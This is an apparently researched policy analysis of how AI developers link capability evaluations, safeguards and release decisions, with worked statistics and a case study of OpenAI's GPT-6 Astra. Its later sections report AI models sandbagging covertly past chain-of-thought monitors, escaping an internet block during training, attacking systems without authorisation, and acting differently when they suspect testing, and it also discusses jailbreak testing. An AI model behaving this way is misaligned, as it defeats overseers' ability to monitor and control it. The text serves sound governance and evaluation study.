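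*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers would state which results would make them give up their conclusion (falsification conditions) and whether they registered these conditions in advance. Reports often omit this information. Developers would also state which results on each test would rule a capability in or out.

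A useful falsification condition describes a specific result that could happen. "We would reconsider if the model proved dangerous" is useless because it leaves open what would count as proof. In the hospital example, the developer could commit to withdrawing a rule-out if the model completed any intrusion in 30 attempts, or if outside testers with better tools completed one within a month. Falsification conditions also work for judgments that combine many kinds of evidence. A developer that relies on a staff survey could commit to treating the capability as not ruled out if more than one respondent puts the chance above 10%.

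### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means writing down the plan for a study, with a date, before collecting the data. It is an established practice in the social sciences, and McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI testing. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the plan should cover at least:

- the version of the model, its tools and the number of attempts;
- the scoring rule, including what happens to cheating, refusals and technical failures;
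- the results that will count as a rule-in, a rule-out or neither;
- what the developer will do if the test turns out to be faulty, and who can approve a change.

It is easy to forget to specify how faulty attempts will be treated, and that choice can decide the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know whether an attempt succeeded decide whether it was valid. That person can still discard an attempt because the practice network crashed, but cannot favour attempts with convenient results.

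In its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said it had "pre-registered" an average score of 80% in the weapons-planning trial as a sign of the dangerous capability. The groups with the model averaged 50% and 57%. The card's account of the trial cites no dated record, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust. Pre-registering a threshold makes it harder to move later but doesn't ensure that it is set at the right level. The AI Lab Watch critique calls the thresholds for the later version of this trial absurd.

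A plan should leave testers free to follow up surprising results with any further analysis, as long as they report it as unplanned. If they depart from the plan, they should publish the result under both the old rule and the new one, as METR did with its three scores.

### Naming the tests that carry the conclusion

A developer that runs six biology tests and decides afterwards which ones matter has much the same freedom as one that chooses among scoring rules. It can give up that freedom by stating in advance which tests the conclusion depends on and how it will combine their results. For example, it might decide that it will require stronger safeguards if either of two tests fails to rule out the capability, and that it will use the other four only as background.

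The same problem arises when a developer tests several versions of a model and can choose which scores to report. Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during training, and some did better in biology while others did better in cybersecurity or autonomy. It gave its decision-makers the highest score any version reached. A rule like this removes the temptation to pick a convenient version, although it may overstate what the released model can do.

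The developer can also state in advance what evidence it will rely on once models saturate a test. Anthropic's survey would have been stronger evidence if the company had decided, before the automated tests stopped working, what the survey would have to show.

### Outside custody of the criteria

A developer that keeps its score thresholds secret can still show that it did not change them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report. If the third party receives the criteria before testing starts, it can also confirm that the developer used them. Anthropic already shares its complete weapons assessment with outside evaluation partners, but partners who receive an assessment only after testing cannot tell from it what the criteria were beforehand.

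A cheaper method is to publish a cryptographic hash of the criteria, a short code that anyone can compute from a document but does not reveal its contents. When the developer later shows the document to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text. The developer must publish only one code for each assessment, because otherwise it could register several sets of criteria and reveal the one that suited the results.

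A custodian also has to be free to report a change. METR states on its website that it accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, although developers have given it access to models and free usage. But its contracts gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its risk report. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions and that Anthropic made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not veto publication.

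## Tying each threshold finding to safeguards that suffice

Once a developer finds that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to decide which safeguards are needed and then judge whether they are enough. The second step is harder to check, because a system card can list a dozen safeguards without showing whether together they reduce the risk to a level the developer has said it will accept.

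### If this threshold, then these safeguards

In most frameworks, the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around such "if-then" commitments and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was a stricter set, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

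A promise of this kind gives a company time to build the safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. But if a developer promises only to have a classifier, even an ineffective one fulfills the promise.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing two measurable thresholds. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of security puzzles. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get past them. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach its own, and the developer pauses development until it does.

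The developer derives the pair from the level of risk it will tolerate. Suppose that in the hospital example, experts estimate that criminal groups using the model without safeguards would carry out 20 extra attacks a year, and the developer will accept at most two. The safeguards then have to stop

1 − (tolerated attacks / attacks without safeguards) = 1 − 2/20 = 90%

of the attacks. If the next model would enable 40 attacks, the safeguards have to stop 95%. Any two of the three quantities determine the third. A developer that tolerates two attacks and can stop only 90% must not release a model that would enable more than 20. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in roughly this position for the worst risks, because few safeguards against them exist and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary.

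Their example, which they label fictional, concerns theft of model weights. If a model scores 60% on the Cybench security puzzles, the developer must maintain the third level on a published scale of weight protection to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence. Even a rough pairing of score and safeguard is useful, though, because the developer has to state how much protection it needs before it chooses the safeguards. Otherwise, it could easily start from the safeguards that already exist and conclude that they are about right.

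### How three frameworks word the requirement

The published frameworks are much less exact. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025.

| Framework | What it specifies in advance | How good the safeguards must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A company plan for each threshold, and recommendations for the whole industry | The recommendations ask for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely |
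| OpenAI | Safeguards before deployment at the High threshold, and during development as well at the Critical threshold | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended level of security for each threshold | A safety case must show that the risk of deployment is acceptable |

None of these standards specifies what share of misuse the safeguards have to stop. OpenAI requires safeguards that are "robust and effective", a phrase METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks, but two careful people could disagree about whether a given filter qualifies. OpenAI does specify that at the Critical threshold, the safeguards have to cover the model while OpenAI is still developing it, even if it never plans a release.

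In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This lets OpenAI protect a model in an isolated test environment differently from one that millions of people use. It also means OpenAI has to judge whether the protections are sufficient each time access changes.

Anthropic is more specific about measures. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, along with access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model weights. It expects, but does not guarantee, that these measures will meet its recommendation to the industry.

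The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation to the industry is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The protections it recommends for the industry would stop even well-resourced groups, and would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The plan does not include that level, and this row of the policy lacks the statement that Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. The plan is therefore the better guide to what a finding will lead to, while the recommendation describes what Anthropic thinks would be enough if every developer followed it.

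Earlier versions of the policy listed required controls, but Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. The objection is reasonable, since a list written today may leave out the safeguard that matters most in two years. Without a list, though, outsiders have nothing to check until the developer writes its argument. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards and seldom specify them in advance. They accept that this may be pragmatic, but it prevents outsiders from judging the safeguards before the risk arrives. A control indicator would avoid much of the problem, because a developer can commit to stopping 90% of misusers without saying how.

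### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

An if-then promise is simplest to apply when the finding is a clear yes or no. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the model had passed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, fit neither case because Anthropic could not determine whether it had the biological weapons capability.

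Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, the first time it had done so. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer that cannot rule out a capability chooses safeguards as if the model had it. The policy also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need anything stronger than ASL-3, so a developer that takes precautions at one threshold must still convincingly rule out the next.

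A developer that is unsure whether its model has a dangerous capability could apply the full safeguards, as Anthropic did, or weaker ones scaled to its uncertainty. Suppose it tolerates two hospital attacks a year and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could enable 20 a year, and otherwise none. The expected number is four, so safeguards that stop half of the attacks would bring it down to two. But if the model does have the capability, those safeguards would leave ten attacks a year, while the full safeguards would leave two. Whether the weaker safeguards are acceptable depends on whether the developer's limit applies to the expected number of attacks or to the number if the model has the capability, so the developer should state which when it sets the limit.

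OpenAI took a similar precaution in August 2026. It said its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability and paused internal work on the model until stricter security was in place (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, the work would have continued for several weeks without safeguards that its framework requires during development.

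Precaution adds computing overhead and makes the public evidence harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that a company that has acted out of uncertainty can make only a weak case to them that the danger is real.

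The approach also works only if the safeguards exist. Anthropic could implement ASL-3 by itself, but it cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". If a developer cannot rule out a capability that calls for that level, it has no adequate safeguard to activate as a precaution. It can either hold the model back or proceed and admit that the safeguards fall short.

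### A finding about future models

A developer can also make a threshold finding before any current model justifies it. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, reports with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, provided that automated research is a plausible cause.

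An early finding is useful if it gets safeguards ready in time. One measure that Anthropic's policy links to this threshold is internal testing that finds more ways past the company's filters than outsiders who are rewarded for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a version of this goal for its chemical and biological weapons filters on 6 October, about a month before the finding.

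The finding itself may not have come early enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the models would have been past that threshold for almost four months before the November determination. The margin for an early warning also has to cover such delays in reaching a finding.

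### The 2025 change to Anthropic's security requirement

A developer that finds its safeguards inadequate can improve them or relax the requirement. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with inside access who are working for a government. The new version, as Anthropic describes it, also excluded sophisticated insiders with no link to a state, and state-compromised insiders of any skill. Anthropic could deploy a model past the threshold only with ASL-3 safeguards in place, so the change made that condition easier to meet.

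The policy's changelog gives a separate reason for each threat. In the biological weapons scenarios, the danger comes from many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also said that few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. In the automated AI research scenarios, the main concern was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

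These are the right kind of reasons because they are based on what the safeguard contributes in the harm scenario. However, a single insider who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. The first reason therefore holds only if such a theft is very unlikely, and the changelog includes no estimate of its likelihood.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on the forum LessWrong that month, objecting that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirement just before it had to meet it. He also doubted that the change was as minor as Anthropic suggested, because outsiders did not know how many employees had the kind of access that the requirement no longer covered.

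The timing is the stronger objection. Anthropic's reasons would have applied equally well a year earlier, and had it made the change then, nobody could have suspected it of fitting the requirement to the security it had. In its favour, Anthropic dated the change and explained it. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such records, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. The changelog entry would have been more convincing if it had also stated whether Anthropic's security met the old wording. Readers would then know whether the release depended on the new wording and, if it did, could scrutinise Anthropic's reasons more closely.

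OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework raises the same issue, because the company began the revision while Astra was close to a threshold. The controls it announced at the time were stricter than before, but readers can still compare what the old and new versions would each have required for Astra.

### Are the safeguards enough?

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has worked out, as above, that its safeguards must stop 90% of persistent misusers, defined as groups that make ten attempts before giving up. Testers try 100 times to get the model's help with an intrusion, and the safeguards block every attempt.

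By the 95% standard for ruling out a success rate, this perfect result shows only that the safeguards' failure rate is no more than about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If each of a group's ten attempts independently had a 3% chance of working, the group would have about a 26% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The safeguards might therefore stop only 74% of groups. They may do much better, but the test has not shown that they meet the requirement.

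To stop 90% of groups that try ten times, the safeguards must let through no more than about 1.05% of attempts. Showing this takes 285 attempts if all are blocked, or about 450 if one gets through. The table gives the corresponding figures for groups that try fewer or more times.

| Attempts per misuser | Share who could get through at a 3% failure rate | Highest failure rate that meets the 90% requirement | Blocked attempts in a row needed to show it |
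|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.05% | 285 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.105% | 2,844 |

The original 100 attempts would have been ample if misusers tried only once. So the number of attempts the developer assumes misusers will make is at least as important as the test result, and that number has to come from the harm scenario.

The developer can also improve the safeguards by limiting attempts. If it closes an account after detecting misuse, and groups manage only three attempts on average before they run out of accounts, a filter that fails on 3% of attempts would let about 9% of the groups through. The developer would then meet the requirement without improving the filter. But this conclusion depends on how easily a group can open new accounts, so the developer needs evidence about that too.

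As in a capability test, the attempts may not be independent. If the testers' 100 attempts were all variations on three ideas, they would provide little evidence about a fourth. Someone trying to misuse the model can also learn from each failure, which would make their tenth attempt more likely to work than their first.

The most serious departure from independence is when one person finds a reliable method and publishes it, so that everyone else succeeds at the first try. For a scenario with many potential misusers, the developer needs to know how long it takes for anyone to find such a method and how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose someone finds one twice a year and the developer takes five days to close each. The safeguards would be down for ten days, or under 3% of the year. This might be adequate against people who act on impulse, but a patient group could wait until the safeguards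 were down.

### Evidence about safeguards

A developer usually has several safeguards, and the requirement applies to their combined effect. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more detailed monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to any new technique for getting past them. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and monitoring misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. But if the requests that get past the filter also tend to get past the monitoring, the figure could be close to 10%. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, so testers need to attack the whole system as users encounter it.

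Independent testers are valuable because the developer wants the safeguards to pass, just as it wants favorable capability results, which also benefit from independent review. Campos and colleagues recommend that outsiders vet the test methods and audit any claimed level of security. The testers' skill and time also matter. If five contractors each spend an afternoon trying to get past a filter and fail, that is weak evidence that the filter works.

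Anthropic built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay members of the public for techniques that get past those safeguards. The comparison used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. Anthropic aimed for the system to find at least as much as all the participants together, and reports that it did. This is good evidence that the internal tests are strong by the standard of the bounties. It is weaker evidence that they match attackers with more time or skill than the participants, and Anthropic expects to face more sophisticated attackers in future.

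In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, collects evidence on whether they suffice, plans how it will reassess them after deployment, and justifies its conclusion that the evidence and the plan are enough. Putting the requirement first is the most useful part, for the same reason that a developer should fix its score thresholds before a capability test. In the worked example, a developer that had written down the 90% requirement and the ten attempts beforehand would have known that 100 tests were too few.

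The fourth step is there because safeguards can get worse without any change to the model, as people share ways around them and build better tools. Campos and colleagues likewise want developers to keep measuring control indicators after release, for example by counting how many conversations get past the safeguards each month. That count includes only the cases the developer detects, so a falling number might mean that the safeguards have improved or that misusers have become better at hiding.

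### Safety cases for safeguards

A safety case puts this evidence into an argument. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer feeds this estimate into a model of how many people would want to misuse the AI, how much effort they would make and how much harm they could do with its help. The result is an estimate of the remaining risk, which the developer can compare with its limit and update as new evidence arrives.

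In the hospital example, the top claim is that the model will lead to no more than two extra attacks a year. It rests on one claim about how many groups would attack hospitals using an unprotected model, and another about the share that the safeguards stop. Test results can support the second claim, but the first depends mostly on expert judgment, and an error in it matters just as much. If the true number of attacks without safeguards were 60 instead of 20, safeguards that stopped exactly 90% would leave six attacks a year, not two.

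Developers have started to publish arguments in a similar form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment exists, safeguards such as monitoring are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also claims that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Developers often leave that assumption unstated, and stating it gives critics something specific to dispute.

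To combine such claims, a reader needs to know what probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If they mean 5% and 55%, which is also a fair reading, the chance is about 2.3%, nearly three times as high. The second claim is rather weak, so the argument relies mostly on the first, and evidence that the model is well aligned matters more here than another layer of monitoring.

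### Using the same harm scenario for both tests

The developer estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the harm that a group of people could do with an unprotected model by the share of that group the safeguards fail to stop. Both numbers must describe the same group. Suppose the capability test concerned criminals with ordinary technical skills, but the developer hired complete beginners to test the filter, which stopped 95% of them. The filter might stop far fewer of the criminals, so using the beginners' 5% failure rate could make the estimate far too low.

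The kind of help people seek has to match as well. A filter that blocks single requests for malicious software may do little to stop the hours of guidance the hospital group needs. The mismatch could also make the safeguards look worse than they are. Getting one answer past the filter might not help the group much if it needs 50 answers in a row and monitoring has 50 chances to detect the misuse.

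The scenario also has to specify how quickly the harm happens. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity by its models. This is a clear control indicator, but whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the speed of the harm. It would probably be adequate against a project that takes weeks in a laboratory, whereas a model that can break into a network in 20 minutes could finish before the alert.

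The access tested also has to match the access an attacker could get. The developer in the hospital example gives security professionals fuller access after an identity check, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Tests of the ordinary product do not cover a group that gets hold of a professional's account. Covering that case requires separate evidence, such as how often the identity check accepts a false applicant and how quickly the developer notices a stolen account.

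The developer can connect the two tests by rerunning the capability test with the safeguards on. In the hospital example, the unprotected model completed four of ten intrusions on the practice network. Testers with the skills of the criminal group could attempt the same intrusions through the public product, with the filter, monitoring and account rules all working. This would also show whether an answer that gets past the filter is good enough to use. Ten attempts would be far too few to demonstrate 90% protection, so the developer would still need a larger and cheaper test of the filter alone. But if testers completed even two or three of the ten, the developer would know that the safeguards were inadequate, whatever the larger test had shown.

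## Making the release decision follow from the evidence

Even safeguards that pass their tests leave some risk, and someone at the company has to decide whether to accept it. An outsider can trace that decision if the record lists the evidence behind the decision and the new evidence that should change it. The table shows such a record for the hospital example, where the developer tolerates two extra attacks a year.

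| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Findings relied on | The unprotected model completed four of ten intrusions, so it has reached the capability threshold. Experts expect 20 extra attacks a year without safeguards. |
| Safeguards in force | Filter, account limits, identity checks, protection of the weights. Testers made 300 attempts and the safeguards blocked them all. |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to two extra attacks a year |
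| Who decided | The chief executive, advised by a safety committee of five |
| Dissent | One committee member expects 40 attacks a year without safeguards |
| What would reverse the decision | Someone publishes a way past the filter that the developer can't close within three days, or investigators link a third attack in one year to the model |

The dissent is worth recording because it affects how much testing is enough. If the member is right, the safeguards have to stop 95% of groups instead of 90%. For groups that try ten times, 300 blocked attempts are enough to show 90%, but showing 95% takes about 585. The chief executive could have met the objection by ordering more tests. Committee members may keep quiet if they expect to be named publicly, so a developer might publish the argument without the name.

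The last entry assumes that the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

### Leaving the choice to staff

Developers often leave the final step to someone's discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that alerts people "who can stop workloads as appropriate". Monitors also flag legitimate activity, which is a good reason not to stop work at every alert. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

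Discretion can also delay a response. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. Mint gives no reason for the delay. OpenAI could keep the human judgment but stop a run by default after 20 minutes, unless the person on call records why the alert is false. Outsiders could check whether staff had followed that rule, which they can't do when the rule is to act "as appropriate".

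### When competitors go ahead

Some clauses let a developer lower its requirements in response to competitors. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

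The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when misusers can go elsewhere. Suppose 20 criminal groups would each attack one hospital with an unprotected model, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half of them. Ten attacks then happen whatever the first developer does. If the first developer's safeguards stop 90% of the other ten groups, the total is 11 attacks, and if it relaxes them to 60%, the total is 14. Relaxing them adds three attacks, but would have added six (from two to eight) without the competitor. The competitor's release therefore halves the benefit of strict safeguards.

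A developer that stopped 60% of groups would still be more protective than the competitor. Every company with such a clause could therefore move towards the standard of the least careful one, another form of risk creep. The duty to announce the adjustment helps, because readers would at least know that the requirement had changed and why.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic again argues that pausing alone may leave the world less safe. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than breaking it once it becomes hard to keep.

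But the change makes Anthropic's decisions harder to trace. Under the old pledge, a reader who knew that the safeguards were inadequate also knew that Anthropic should pause. Now the reader also has to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on competitors' unreleased models. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause during a close race, when they are under the most pressure to skimp on safeguards. The threat of a pause also gave Anthropic a reason to have safeguards ready.

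An agreement among developers would remove much of the reason for such clauses. In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies called for slower development, as Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra is one of the best documented so far. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced precautions the next day, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later with the most advanced cyber functions restricted.

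The precautions in August gave OpenAI more than three weeks to strengthen its safeguards before it made the finding. However, its post of 1 September describes a new round of attacks on the safeguards as still under way. The system card, published on the day of the release, reports new rounds as complete. OpenAI apparently announced its conclusion before it had all the evidence. The conclusion may still be correct, but a bad result in those two days would have forced the company to retract a public statement.

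The finding also rests on judgment. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra two such targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it only for safety and to validate its results. Astra broke into a weakened build of the browser after 29 hours and the official release after 12 more. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system. In separate tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

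Two systems are not "many", and Irregular's result could have supported a lower rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which committed it to stronger safeguards. But it published no score that would have changed its finding on cyber capability, although it did publish such scores for its biology tests.

The table shows which of the six links outsiders can follow for Astra's cyber risk. Some of the missing material may be in the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI summarises that report in the card but doesn't publish it, partly because the details could help attackers.

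| Link | What OpenAI published | What the public account lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario to capability | Three scenarios (a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system), plus harm from the model acting without authorisation | Its assessment of how much Astra would help in each scenario |
| 2. Capability to test | Descriptions of the benchmarks and expert-led tests | Which test bears on which scenario |
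| 3. Test to score threshold | The Critical threshold in words | The scores that would count as reaching it |
| 4. Result to finding | The main results and the finding | How it weighed Irregular's result on hardened targets |
| 5. Finding to safeguards | A detailed list of safeguards, with many test results | The share of misuse that they have to stop |
| 6. Safeguards to decision | A Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient | Names, any dissent, the amount of risk accepted, and what would reverse the decision |

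The restriction on cyber functions makes a large difference to ordinary users. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker can use a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the standard release completed 2.4% of such requests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted security professionals.

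Determined attackers are a harder test. Against prompts designed to defeat its training, the model alone refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests. OpenAI also uses filters and account checks. Four outside firms found no bypass of the safeguards that OpenAI's criteria would class as serious. OpenAI's own searches found new bypasses, which it then worked to block. These results are encouraging, but without a required level of protection, readers can't tell how close the safeguards came to being inadequate.

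### The risk that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might cause harm without a malicious user. One safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitoring among its seven main points about the release.

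The decline was large in some tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of the company's monitoring caught about 2% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. The company promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it doesn't state the limit, so readers will find it hard to tell whether a future model has passed it.

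OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers the model's alignment the main protection. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, but the improvement was about as large in the cases where neither model's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, and Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

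Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also weaken the alignment argument. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI already knew about this behaviour because AISI had tested the model before its release. According to the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. AISI cautions that Astra often suspected the setting was simulated and might act differently in a real one.

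OpenAI's own test had ranked the models in the opposite order. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then tested its models by giving them a very difficult task with a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that OpenAI improved Astra most in situations resembling the incident it knew about. If OpenAI had stated beforehand what rate of unauthorised attacks in outside tests would lead it to reconsider its release decision, readers could judge whether AISI's finding should do so.

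### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the newspaper report that article draws on did not name them. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks. Mint describes a choice between making a model more persistent and making sure it does nothing unauthorised.

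OpenAI's published thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not deceiving users. The decision could still follow from the framework. A model at the Critical cyber level needs protection against its own unauthorised actions, so if GPT-6.1 was as capable as GPT-6, worse alignment could have left its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI also has alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before wide internal use, so the company may have a written standard that it hasn't published. But Jain cited neither in the reported explanation, and on the public evidence the decision looks like a judgment made outside the published thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, the Critical threshold clearly led to the August pause and the stronger safeguards, but the final decision to release rested on judgment.

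OpenAI may have been applying a simpler rule in both cases, releasing a model if it behaves better than the one before. That rule is easy to check but ignores how much damage each model could do. Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each serious misstep by Astra did three times as much harm because Astra is better at breaking into systems, its expected harm over the same tasks would still be about 40% higher (34 × 3 / 73 ≈ 1.4).

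OpenAI may well have been right to shelve GPT-6.1, even though it meant giving up a major launch. But a decision not to release also needs a record of what would reverse it. Without the names of the two evaluations or the required scores, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a later version has met the original standard or OpenAI has lowered it.

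## Writing and checking a Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

Outsiders cannot find out what would reverse OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include this kind of information in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### The Code's legal standing

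Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the risks of large-scale harm that come with the strongest abilities. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the requirement covers models trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

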